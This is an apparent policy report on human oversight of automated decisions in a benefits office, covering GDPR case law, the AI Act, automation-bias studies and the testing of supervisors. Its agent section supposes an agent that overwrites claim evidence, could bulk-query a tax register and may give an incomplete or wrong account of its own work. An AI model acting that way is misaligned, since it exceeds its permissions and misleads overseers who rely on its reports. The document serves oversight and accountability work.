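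The junior minister for digitisation promised to work with the organisations on the shortcomings. The Netherlands Court of Audit found the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying" because they seemed to conflict with the minister's intentions. The government opened its public algorithm register that December. The auditors' 2024 survey of AI in central government covered other systems, so it doesn't show whether the six failures from 2022 have been fixed.

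### AI that arrives without a purchase

The Dutch organisations at least knew they had outsourced something, but AI can also enter an office without anyone deciding to buy it. A supplier may replace the fixed rules in its claims software with a model that learns from past claims, and describe the change in the update notes as "improved accuracy". The maker of the office's word processor may add a writing assistant to every licence. An official with a backlog may paste a claim into a chatbot on a personal phone.

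Under Article 25 of the AI Act (text on EUR-Lex), an organisation that turns a general tool into a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on a provider's legal duties. This could happen to the office if officials started using the writing assistant to judge who qualifies for support. The original supplier must then hand over the necessary documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its product into a high-risk system. Suppliers of general office software have an obvious reason to put such a sentence in their terms. The office could then have a provider's duties without the information it needs to fulfil them.

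Contracts and technical settings can make such changes easier to notice:

| How AI arrives | What to agree | What to set up |
|---|---|---|
| Update to the claims software | 30 days' notice of any change to a model, rule or threshold, and a new version number each time | Keep the old version until the new one has passed a test |
| Assistant in office software | New AI features arrive switched off | Let only administrators switch them on, and log when they do |
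| Staff's own tools | A staff rule on permitted tools, and an approved alternative | Log connections from office computers to outside AI services |

The office could also test for unannounced changes by running the same 50 closed claims through the software every month and comparing the results. If an update alters the output for 4 per cent of claims, there is about an 87 per cent chance (1 − 0.96⁵⁰) that it will alter the output for at least one of the 50. The test claims have to resemble the real ones, because a test set with no files of more than thirty pages won't detect an update that affects only those files. Language models can also word the same summary differently each time, so the tester should compare the facts in the summaries, such as whether they mention arrears.

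None of this would detect an official's use of a private phone. A ban may reduce that use, but it also gives staff a reason to hide it. The office would probably learn more by providing an approved tool that keeps a log and asking on the decision form what other software the official used. People will only answer truthfully if doing so doesn't get them into trouble.

### Objections about cost, trade secrets and security

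According to the British guidance, most teams need three to five hours to write a transparency record once they have the information. At four hours each, a city with 40 tools would need 160 hours, or about a month of one person's work. Gathering the information may take much longer, especially if the office has to ask the supplier several times. Case logs also cost money to build and store. The office could start with the components that can lead to a refusal and keep full logs only for those.

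A large software company may refuse a small city's contract terms. Several cities could negotiate together. If that fails, the monthly test still works because it needs no cooperation from the supplier.

Suppliers may object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* responds by asking only for general information, and advises public bodies to go through the questions with a reluctant supplier. Most of what the benefits manager needs, such as a version number, the date of a change and the output for one claim, does not reveal how a model works. A supplier has a better case for protecting its code or training data, which an independent tester could examine under a confidentiality agreement.

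The security objection is stronger for published records than for internal ones, because a fraudster who knows the exact threshold for a risk flag can stay just below it. British guidance suggests leaving out such details while still explaining how the tool fits into the decision, and completing an internal record even when none of it can be published. It also calls obscurity "a weak cyber security defence". The case log poses a privacy risk, because it holds information about a claimant's finances and an official's working habits in one place. The office should restrict who can read the log and record each time someone does. Most of the nine Dutch organisations lacked controls of this kind.

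### Why agents need a record of permissions and actions

The system description is less informative for AI agents, because an agent can choose different steps each time. Suppose the office has an agent that checks claimants' incomes, with tools to read the file, query the tax register, search the web, email the claimant, change the income field and close the claim. On Monday it reads a payslip and stops. On Tuesday the payslip is blurred, so it queries the tax register and overwrites the income the claimant entered. The inventory entry and software version are the same on both days, so you can't tell from them that the agent changed the evidence on Tuesday.

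Nobody could list every route in advance. If the agent takes between one and four steps and can use any tool at each step, it has

6 + 6² + 6³ + 6⁴ = 1,554

possible sequences, before counting what it might type into each tool. A list of its permissions needs only six lines. The office should therefore record what the agent may do, and then log what it actually does on each claim.

IMDA's 2026 framework for agentic AI similarly asks organisations to limit risks in advance, make people accountable, build in technical controls and inform the people who use the agents. An organisation should give an agent only the tools and data its task requires. Each agent should have its own identity, linked to a person or department that answers for it, so that records distinguish the agent's actions from an official's. An agent acting for an official should not have wider permissions than that official.

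That last rule may still allow too much. An official may be authorised to look up any of 50,000 residents in the tax register but look up only ten a day. An agent with the same permission could look up all of them overnight, so the permission record should also limit how many records the agent may open, and for which claims.

IMDA's framework is voluntary. EU law has no separate category for agents, and the European Commission says the rules for AI systems and models apply to them. So an agent that helps decide benefits could come under the AI Act's logging duty from December 2027, although that duty doesn't specifically require a list of the tools the agent used.

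For Tuesday's claim, a useful log would show the old and new income figures, the register entry behind the change, the permission that allowed it and whether anyone approved it. The register and the claims database should generate these entries, because an agent's own account of its work can be incomplete or wrong. If the agent passes part of the task to another agent, both need to attach the same claim number to their actions so that the manager can connect those actions.

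Permissions need a change history too. Giving the agent a seventh tool would raise the number of possible sequences from 1,554 to 2,800. The office should test and date that change as carefully as a new version of the software, even if the supplier hasn't changed the code.

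## What people must be told about automation in decisions on them

The claimant who lost the housing support claim in March knows what the forty pages contain. The official opened only two of them, and the manager has not seen the file. If the refusal letter gives only the official's reason, "No evidence of arrears", the claimant may assume that someone read all the pages and found them unconvincing. If the letter also mentions that a program summarised the documents, and includes its half-page summary, the claimant can quickly check whether the arrears are in it. If they aren't, the manager gets a complaint about the program, which is much easier to act on than another complaint about a refusal.

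For similar reasons, Crick's *Human rights in the loop* (2026) treats notice, reasons and a way to challenge decisions as parts of the same system as monitoring and technical intervention. Crick is chief scientific adviser to a British government department but wrote in a personal capacity.

Telling people which tools were used also makes complaints easier to sort. In the invented office described earlier, a failed component added only eight complaints to the usual 50 a month. Suppose each decision letter lists the tools used on the claim and the complaint form repeats the list. The office could then count complaints about claims that went through this component separately, and would see them rise from two a month to ten. Chance alone would produce ten or more about once in 20,000 months.

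An office can't tell people about a tool it doesn't know it has, such as a drafting assistant added in a software update. A legal duty to inform people still gives the office a reason to look for such tools.

### What the GDPR requires for solely automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, applies its strictest rules to solely automated decisions, meaning those made without meaningful human involvement. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to such a decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice reads this as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it. Decisions are exempt if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

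Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own suitable safeguards.

Articles 13 to 15 require organisations to disclose this kind of decision-making and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Article 13 applies when an organisation collects data from the person, Article 14 when it gets the data from somewhere else, and Article 15 when the person asks.

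Article 15 also lets people obtain a copy of their personal data, no matter how the organisation made its decision. The claimant could probably use this right to get both the error score and the summary. But they would have to think to ask, and the copy alone wouldn't show what the official did with either one.

### SCHUFA and the score that banks followed

The leading case on what counts as an automated decision is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit-scoring company. A lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.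 The data protection commissioner in Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to do more, so OQ went to court.

Article 22 applied only if there was a decision, it was based solely on automated processing, and it significantly affected OQ. The court held that "decision" is broad enough to include the calculation of a credit score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling (the use of personal data to evaluate someone). As for the effect, the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases.

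The CJEU also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. OQ would have a right to an explanation from the bank, but a bank generally doesn't know how the score works. SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, because it would not have made a decision.

The ruling treats the scoring as a decision in its own right when another organisation "draws strongly" on the score. Such scoring is unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies, and the scoring company itself must explain it.

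How far this reaches depends on the facts of each case. A 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, points out that the score counted as a decision because of the finding about banks' behaviour. Many components have less influence than that score. The risk flag in the invented trial described earlier clearly mattered, but a court might not conclude that the caseworkers drew strongly on it.

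The benefits office differs from SCHUFA in two other ways. The same organisation holds the score and makes the decision, so the court's worry that nobody could give an explanation is weaker. The half-page summary also doesn't predict or recommend anything, so it would be hard to call it a decision, even if leaving out the arrears settled the outcome.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria and the explanation that didn't fit

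In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU dealt with what an explanation has to contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score it sent her indicated very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

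An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that Dun & Bradstreet had already done enough, although the company had added nothing since. CK went to court again, and the judges appointed an expert. The expert thought CK needed her own data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges that produced each value. To let CK check all this, the expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers.

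The CJEU, by contrast, held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would meet that standard. It might be enough to explain how far different data would have changed the result. In the benefits office, for example, the claimant might learn that if the rent on the form had matched the tenancy agreement, their error score would have been 55 instead of 71 and their claim would have avoided the slow queue.

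The score CK received didn't fit the refusal. The court said that if the refusal was based on a different profile, she was entitled to see that profile, and Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain why the two differed. The phone company might never have noticed the discrepancy, because it had no reason to compare its supplier's assessment with what the supplier told the customer.

The court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access to information whenever it would reveal a trade secret. A company that wants to withhold information for this reason has to show it to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. This compromise is sensible but slow. The ruling came more than five years after the first Austrian judgment in CK's favour.

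### Why it can pay to add a nominal human

The GDPR's special duties to explain apply only to solely automated decisions, which gives organisations a reason to add a person to the process. For example, a hypothetical bank uses a score to decide 10,000 loan applications a month and hires a clerk to click "confirm" on each one. At 20 seconds each, this takes the clerk about 56 hours a month. If nobody examines what the clerk does, the bank can call every refusal a human decision and stop mentioning the score.

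Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's local authorities, describes two roles for human review under British data protection law. Review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and the law also requires it as a safeguard. An organisation might therefore present a reviewer's click of approval both as evidence that the strict rules for solely automated decisions don't apply and as proof that it takes oversight seriously.

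*Humanwashing*, named by analogy with greenwashing, argues that a vague mention of a human in the loop makes a system look safer than it is. It also argues that most AI systems probably fall outside the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions, and suggests that the public will learn "not much" about those systems. The paper describes the same incentive to claim human involvement in a proposed EU law, since withdrawn, on compensation for harm caused by AI, which excluded systems in which a human played a role.

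The argument about incentives is convincing, but the paper overstates the legal gap. It treats the whole of Article 15 as limited to solely automated decisions, when people can request a copy of their data after any decision. It also doesn't measure how often organisations add a person just to escape the rules.

Courts and regulators look at what the human reviewer does when they judge whether a decision is solely automated. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection regulator (AP), quotes EU guidelines under which an organisation can't escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". According to the draft, it matters whether reviewers can consider facts the algorithm lacks, correct its data and overrule its result. For example, if an algorithm flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, a reviewer who can see that the worker had a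 dentist's appointment and act on it adds something to the decision. If reviewers have no room for such judgements, the decision may still count as solely automated.

The draft also warns about instructions from management. In one of its examples, a firm that assesses insurance claims tells its reviewers not to side with policyholders too often. Even if those reviewers read every file, they may not be free to disagree with the algorithm.

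The official who handled the March claim may not have met these standards, because they were apparently free to disagree with the draft refusal but barely looked at the evidence.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this kind of test in April 2023, when it ruled that Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts by automated decision because its staff's involvement had been little more than symbolic. Regulators can also examine how decisions are made in practice. The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded that many employers who automate recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. The employers often didn't realise this, which suggests that as much automation may be hidden through ignorance as through deliberate evasion.

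These examples show that having a human nominally involved is not a reliable legal defence. But the defence fails only if someone investigates, and a rejected applicant who doesn't know that software was involved is unlikely to ask for an investigation. The ICO avoided this problem by going to employers directly, but it can only do that for a small fraction of them.

### Newer duties in the EU, Britain and Australia

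The EU's AI Act removes some of the advantage of adding a nominal human to an automated decision. Under Article 26(11), a deployer must tell people when it uses certain high-risk systems to make or help make decisions about them. The listed uses include assessing eligibility for public benefits and checking creditworthiness. The duty therefore applies even if an official reads every page of the file. It is due to start in December 2027, with most of the Act's other duties for deployers.

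Article 86 of the AI Act also lets people request an explanation of a decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they must believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide one, so it matters most for decisions outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

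Article 50 deals mainly with other situations. People must be able to tell that they are dealing with a chatbot, for example, and deployers must disclose deepfakes and the use of emotion recognition. The article would cover a chatbot that helped the claimant fill in the form, but probably not a summary only the official reads or a letter the official signs.

The AI Act's exemption for preparatory work is also a loophole. If the supplier of the summary tool successfully relied on it, the office would not have to tell the claimant about the summary under Article 26(11) or explain it under Article 86.

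Britain has kept the older dividing line between solely automated decisions and those with meaningful human involvement. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the British version of Article 22, and its safeguards have applied since 5 February 2026. After a significant decision based solely on automated processing, people have the right to receive information about it, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) notes that these safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even where AI materially influences the outcome.

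Much therefore depends on what "meaningful" means. While the bill was before the House of Lords, Clement-Jones (2025), a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed that the government either define the term within six months of the law passing or explain why no definition was needed. The Act itself requires only that anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. That should make it harder to pass off a rubber-stamped score as a human decision, but it helps less with a summary, which may not be profiling.

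The Act made automated decisions easier to use, because most no longer need one of the GDPR's three exceptions. Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told a parliamentary committee that it had "decimated" people's protections against such decisions, Computer Weekly reported. That word seems too strong for the rules on notice. A person refused by software alone still has a right to information, and the gap for decisions that an official signs already existed under the old law.

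From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act will have to describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty applies when a computer program uses personal information to make a decision that could significantly affect someone, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making such a decision. The policy must list the kinds of decisions and the kinds of information used.

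The Privacy Act's duty to describe automated decisions in a privacy policy covers more software than the AI Act does, because it applies to computer programs whether or not they use AI. A program that sorts benefit claims by a fixed rule could count. The duty still applies when a person signs the decision. But a privacy policy describes decisions in general, so claimants would not learn whether a program had affected their claim or what it had produced. The Privacy Act also leaves out most small businesses and state and local government, which make many such decisions.

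### What the UK's Joint Committee recommended

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (14 September 2026) found that people are often unaware that AI is being used in ways that affect their rights, and that gaps between regulators leave some of them without redress. Its examples include systems that profile prisoners and systems that flag workers for disciplinary action without good reason. The report followed an inquiry by members of both Houses of Parliament, with ten evidence sessions and more than 70 written submissions.

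The committee wants a dedicated AI law. Under it, organisations that deploy systems with significant effects on people would have to disclose when they use AI and give a "full and comprehensible explanation" of what they use it for, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026). The committee does not appear to limit this duty to decisions made without a human, so it would cover the benefits official's score and summary. It might not cover a fixed sorting rule, which may not count as AI.

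The Joint Committee on Human Rights also wants stronger data protection rules. A summary published with its report, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), rejects the idea that merely having a human in the loop amounts to meaningful involvement. According to Crick, the committee thinks a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. The committee also proposes a single AI oversight body where people could raise concerns, which would help applicants who know AI was involved but don't know which regulator to contact.

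The government had two months to reply. On 1 December the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), signed by ten campaigners and academics, complained that the 14 November deadline had passed without a response.

### What one refused claimant would learn

The March refusal is a useful test because the official took part but read very little. The table assumes that each law covers the office and that no exemption for fraud or security applies.

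| Rules | What the claimant learns without asking | What the claimant can get by asking |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, if the official's review was meaningful | Nothing specific about automation | A copy of their data, probably including the score and summary |
| GDPR, if the review was nominal | That the office uses automated decision-making, its logic and its likely consequences | The copy, and an explanation of how the office used their data to reach the result |
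| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | That the office used a high-risk system, which probably covers the score but perhaps not the summary | The role of that system and the main elements of the decision |
| UK law, if the review was meaningful | Nothing specific about automation | A copy of their data |
| UK law, if the review was nominal | Information about the decision and how to challenge it | The copy, and meaningful information about the logic |
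| Australian law, from 10 December 2026 | Only a general description, if they read the privacy policy | A copy of their personal information, but no explanation under the new duty |
| Joint Committee's proposal | That the office used AI, and what for | Left to a future bill |

Of the laws in the table, only the AI Act would both cover a decision in which the official took a real part and require the office to inform the claimant directly. Even under that Act, the office might tell the claimant about the score but not the summary, which is the document the claimant can best check because they know what they sent.

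The office could close this gap without a new law by adding three sentences to the refusal letter: "A computer program estimated that your claim was likely to contain an error. Another program summarised your documents for the official who decided your claim. Please tell us if the enclosed summary leaves out anything important."

### Whether anyone reads notices, and what they do next

People do ignore notices. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network. About three quarters skipped the privacy policy, and nearly all missed a clause in the terms of service that required them to hand over their first-born child. This counts against the Australian approach, which puts the information in a document that few people open. It is weaker evidence about refusal letters, because someone who has just lost money for their rent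 has more reason to read carefully than a student signing up for a website.

Organisations may also fail to give notice. New York City requires employers to tell job candidates about certain automated hiring tools and to publish bias audits of them. Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Employers that posted no notice may still have complied, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. Such a rule is hard to enforce when only the employer can measure how much a tool influences its decisions.

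A notice can be accurate but too general to use. CK couldn't have challenged anything knowing only that there was "equal weighting", and a letter stating that "we may use automated tools" would be no more help to the claimant. Crick similarly points out that a general description of how a system works may not show what happened in an individual case. Enclosing the summary avoids this problem because the claimant can compare it with their own documents.

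The objection about gaming is more serious for some components than for others. In the Austrian case, the court suggested explaining how different data would have changed a score. That could help a dishonest claimant stay below the threshold, but an honest claimant needs the same information to correct a mistyped rent. One compromise is to disclose the facts that counted against the claimant but withhold the exact threshold, as long as a court or regulator can see it. The objection is much weaker for the summary, because a claimant gains little by learning which of their own documents it left out.

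There is less evidence on whether better notices lead people to report faults. OQ and CK used what they learned to challenge a company, but they were unusually persistent, and most people never appeal. The office could test this with a small trial. In an invented example, the office has refused 1,000 claims that went through the summary tool, and it encloses the summary with a random half of the refusal letters. Ten of the 500 people who get the usual letter report an omission that the file confirms, compared with 30 of the 500 who also get the summary. The difference is 4 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from about 1.6 to 6.4. The office would then send the summary to the other 500 so that nobody lost the chance to correct a mistake.

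The manager should also count unfounded complaints. If the enclosed summaries led to 60 extra unfounded complaints, and each took half an hour to check, staff would have spent 30 hours on them to find the 20 additional faults. That may be worthwhile if the faults include missing rent arrears, but may not be if most of them are misspelt street names.

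## How to equip supervisors and test whether they catch errors

By the time a claimant points out that a summary left out the rent arrears, the office has already refused the claim. Until then, the office depends on officials to catch such errors and on the benefits manager to notice if they stop catching them. In studies, people have done this poorly enough that an office should test its own staff before relying on them.

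### What 41 oversight policies took for granted

To see what governments expect of human overseers, Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official texts. They take three approaches, and Green doubts all of them:

| What the policy relies on | Number of policies | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
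| Limits on "solely" automated decisions | 20 | A nominal human is enough to avoid the limits |
| Officials' discretion to overrule the algorithm | 14 | People often overrule good advice and follow bad advice |
| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | No policy defines it, and its usual ingredients don't reliably improve decisions |

The evidence behind these objections shows people trusting algorithms both too much and too little. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. Judges in several parts of the United States often departed from risk assessments, frequently to detain people the tool had recommended releasing. A high rate of overruling therefore doesn't prove that oversight is good. Green also mentions a more encouraging case, in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overruled many of their screening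 tool's errors. Since oversight works in some places and fails in others, an agency can't assume its own will work.

Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency publish a report showing that the algorithm suits the decision and that staff can oversee it. Developers would test people and the algorithm together, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the professionals who will use it. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, approves surveillance technology. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring how staff use the algorithm. None of the 41 policies required anyone to test people and algorithms together before an algorithm was used.

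This puts the burden of proof on the agency, which is better placed to run a test than the people it refuses. But the requirement takes effect only when an agency knows it is adopting an algorithm, so it would not cover a drafting assistant added by a software update. Green's evidence also concerns people who judge individual outputs, like the benefits official, so a manager who reads monthly totals needs a different test.

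### Missing information and missing authority

EDPS lists mistaken assumptions about the people who oversee automated decisions, several of them about authority. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm in Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers were formally allowed to change a person's category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above. A policy that only gave advisers discretion would have changed very little.

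Staff may also hold back without any explicit ban. The EU's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, which EDPS summarises. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests. An official who believes the office wants fewer approvals may therefore let a doubtful refusal through.

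Explanations can make errors harder to spot. EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Their choices got worse when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. In the benefits office, the note "income differs from last year" might make a risk score more convincing without making it more accurate. The two income figures and their sources would be more useful to the official, who could check them.

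### How well doctors notice wrong advice

Many of the controlled experiments come from medicine, where researchers can compare a doctor's answer with an established diagnosis. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

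| Radiologists' experience | Ratings correct when the suggestion was right | Ratings correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong after a wrong suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. It warns against applying the figures directly to hospitals, because the experiment measured responses to supposed AI advice rather than to a working product. The suggestions were also wrong in 30 per cent of the later cases, which a hospital would be unlikely to tolerate for long.

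A newer experiment is closer to the manager's problem because its AI started out reliable and then deteriorated. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They describe the participants as physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. The participants read that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation. The researchers set its accuracy at 90 per cent for the first ten recordings, 60 per cent for the next ten, 50 per cent for the third set and zero for the last. In the last set, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording to give participants another clue that something was wrong.

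The participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first set to 58 per cent in the last. Afterwards only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

Half of the participants had to classify each sound themselves before seeing the AI's answer. The researchers expected this precaution, which psychologists call cognitive forcing, to help. But in the last set this group got 52 per cent right, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, the 95 per cent interval for that gap runs from about −2 to 27 percentage points. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to think that forming a view first does harm, but it does show that the precaution can fail badly.

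Before they saw the AI's answer, this group did about equally well in all four sets, so the problem wasn't a lack of skill. They then changed some correct answers to match an AI that was wrong every time. Their confidence in their own first judgements fell sooner than their trust in the AI, and Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 per cent led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI. An office can still ask officials for a provisional view to measure the software's influence, but it shouldn't expect this to catch the errors.

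Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight. People and AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people alone. Their participants missed the first standard when the AI was good, scoring 81 per cent while the AI alone scored 90. When the AI was bad, they did better than the AI but worse than they would have done alone. The laboratory setting leaves out the tiredness and interruptions of a hospital, which would probably worsen the results, but also the patient's other symptoms, which might help. A real fault might also be less extreme than an AI that is always wrong.

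Errors of omission seem especially hard to catch. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which the median share of cancers that readers detected fell from 71 to 39 per cent when the AI had missed the cancer. The readers also spent less time looking at those images. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, similarly points out that a person checking text has to recognise what is absent. An official has the same difficulty when a summary leaves out the arrears.

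Human review can still be worthwhile. According to *For the record*, review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one of 50 AI drafts described a splint and a dressing that the patient never received. Five of the six doctors removed the passage, and the least experienced one left it in. Invented treatment may be easier to spot than missing treatment, because a doctor can check words that are on the page.

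### Whether it helps to know that AI was involved

If knowing about a component makes people more careful, telling the official that a program wrote the summary would be an easy improvement. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested a similar idea in *Do as AI say*. They gave 138 radiologists and 127 other physicians eight chest X-rays, each with diagnostic advice written by human experts. Each participant received six correct pieces of advice and two wrong ones. Half believed the advice came from an AI system, and the rest believed it came from an experienced radiologist.

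The label made no significant difference to the accuracy of their diagnoses. Wrong advice made them much less accurate: 28 per cent of the radiologists and 42 per cent of the other physicians gave a wrong diagnosis both times they received it. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from AI, but this didn't stop them from following it. A manager therefore shouldn't take officials' scepticism about AI in a staff survey as evidence that they check its work.

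*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports a later experiment with the same materials but only correct advice. This time, physicians were more accurate when they thought the advice came from AI, possibly because the label made them more willing to follow it. That would help only when the advice was right.

In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked 447 software engineers at Microsoft to review four pieces of code. Each came with a statement about whether its author had used AI. The statement had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author, or on how many comments reviewers left. But reviewers rated identical code lower when it was labeled as a junior engineer's work.

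Butler and colleagues think the AI label had no effect because almost all the engineers used AI to write code. Earlier studies they cite found that people thought less of work labelled as AI-assisted, or rejected machine-labelled code more often. But rejecting more code doesn't necessarily mean finding more faults. Three of the four pieces of code in the Microsoft experiment contained planted bugs, and a count of comments doesn't show how many of those bugs the reviewers found. Some reviewers may also have overlooked the AI statement, which was part of a short message beside the code.

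Even specialists may be unable to tell whether unlabelled work came from an AI system. In *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China*, three senior radiologists reviewed diagnostic material from either a junior colleague or an AI system. They identified the source correctly in 407 cases, wrongly in 378, and were unsure in 734. When they gave an answer, they were right 52 per cent of the time, which is close to chance.

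People can learn to recognise some AI writing. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025) tested readers on 60 articles, half of them written by AI. Most people did little better than chance, but five frequent users of such tools were highly accurate. The manager could ask a colleague who often uses these tools to read a sample of refusal letters and identify any that look machine-written. Text from newer models may be harder to spot, and the method doesn't work for scores or sorting rules because they contain no prose to judge.

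In the three experiments with labels, everyone knew they were looking at advice or a colleague's work, and the label only changed what they believed about its origin. The benefits official may think the half-page summary is simply part of the file. The experiments don't show whether that official would check the original documents more often after learning that a program had written the summary, but they do suggest that an "AI-generated" label won't achieve much by itself.

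### Time, evidence, authority and practice

Supervisors need enough time for each case, and the manager can work out how much without knowing anything about the software. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal documents from Cigna, an American health insurer. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software picked out claims where the treatment wasn't one Cigna would pay for given the diagnosis, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches.

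Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the process speeds up payment for common, inexpensive tests and treatments, and that because the review takes place after treatment, nobody is denied care. Cigna's reply doesn't address who pays the bill or how a doctor could assess a claim in 1.2 seconds. At that rate, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours of doctors' time. Nobody can read a medical record that fast, so something other than the doctor's review must have settled the outcome. This speed doesn't show how many refusals were wrong, since a simple mismatch might sometimes justify one.

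The benefits manager can do the same calculation. If an official works seven hours a day and closes 60 files, each file gets seven minutes on average. A forty-page file takes half an hour to read, so the official could read at most 14 of them in full each day. If most files are that long, the official must be relying on something shorter, and the manager should find out what it is.

Adding reviewers doesn't help unless they have independent evidence. EDPS recommends that a second person check critical decisions, either after the first or in parallel without seeing the first person's answer. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each official who reads the original documents overlooks half of the facts missing from the summaries. Two officials working independently would both overlook only a quarter (0.5 × 0.5). But officials who read only the summary can't find what is missing from it,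 however many of them there are. The second reviewer should therefore start from the claimant's documents.

A manager with the authority to stop the software must also have a way to cope without it. If the manager switches off the summary tool, the official who closed 60 files a day can close only 14, and claimants who need money for rent will wait. A manager who foresees that backlog may keep a doubtful tool running. It would help to agree beforehand that approvals can continue while officials recheck only the refusals, and to practise this for a day. The office should also drop any target for files closed during a stoppage, because a target gives officials a reason to go back to the summaries.

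EDPS recommends showing staff real examples of the system's failures during training, because this can reduce automation bias. Green notes that training doesn't eliminate it. The manager therefore can't treat a certificate of attendance as evidence that officials catch errors, and has to measure what they catch.

### Testing with seeded errors

A seeded error is a known wrong output that a tester places among real ones to see whether the supervisor catches it. X-ray bag screening already uses this technique. Software inserts pictures of fictional threats at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screener whether they caught or missed one. The EDPS recommends the technique because overseers who rarely see a failure become less attentive.

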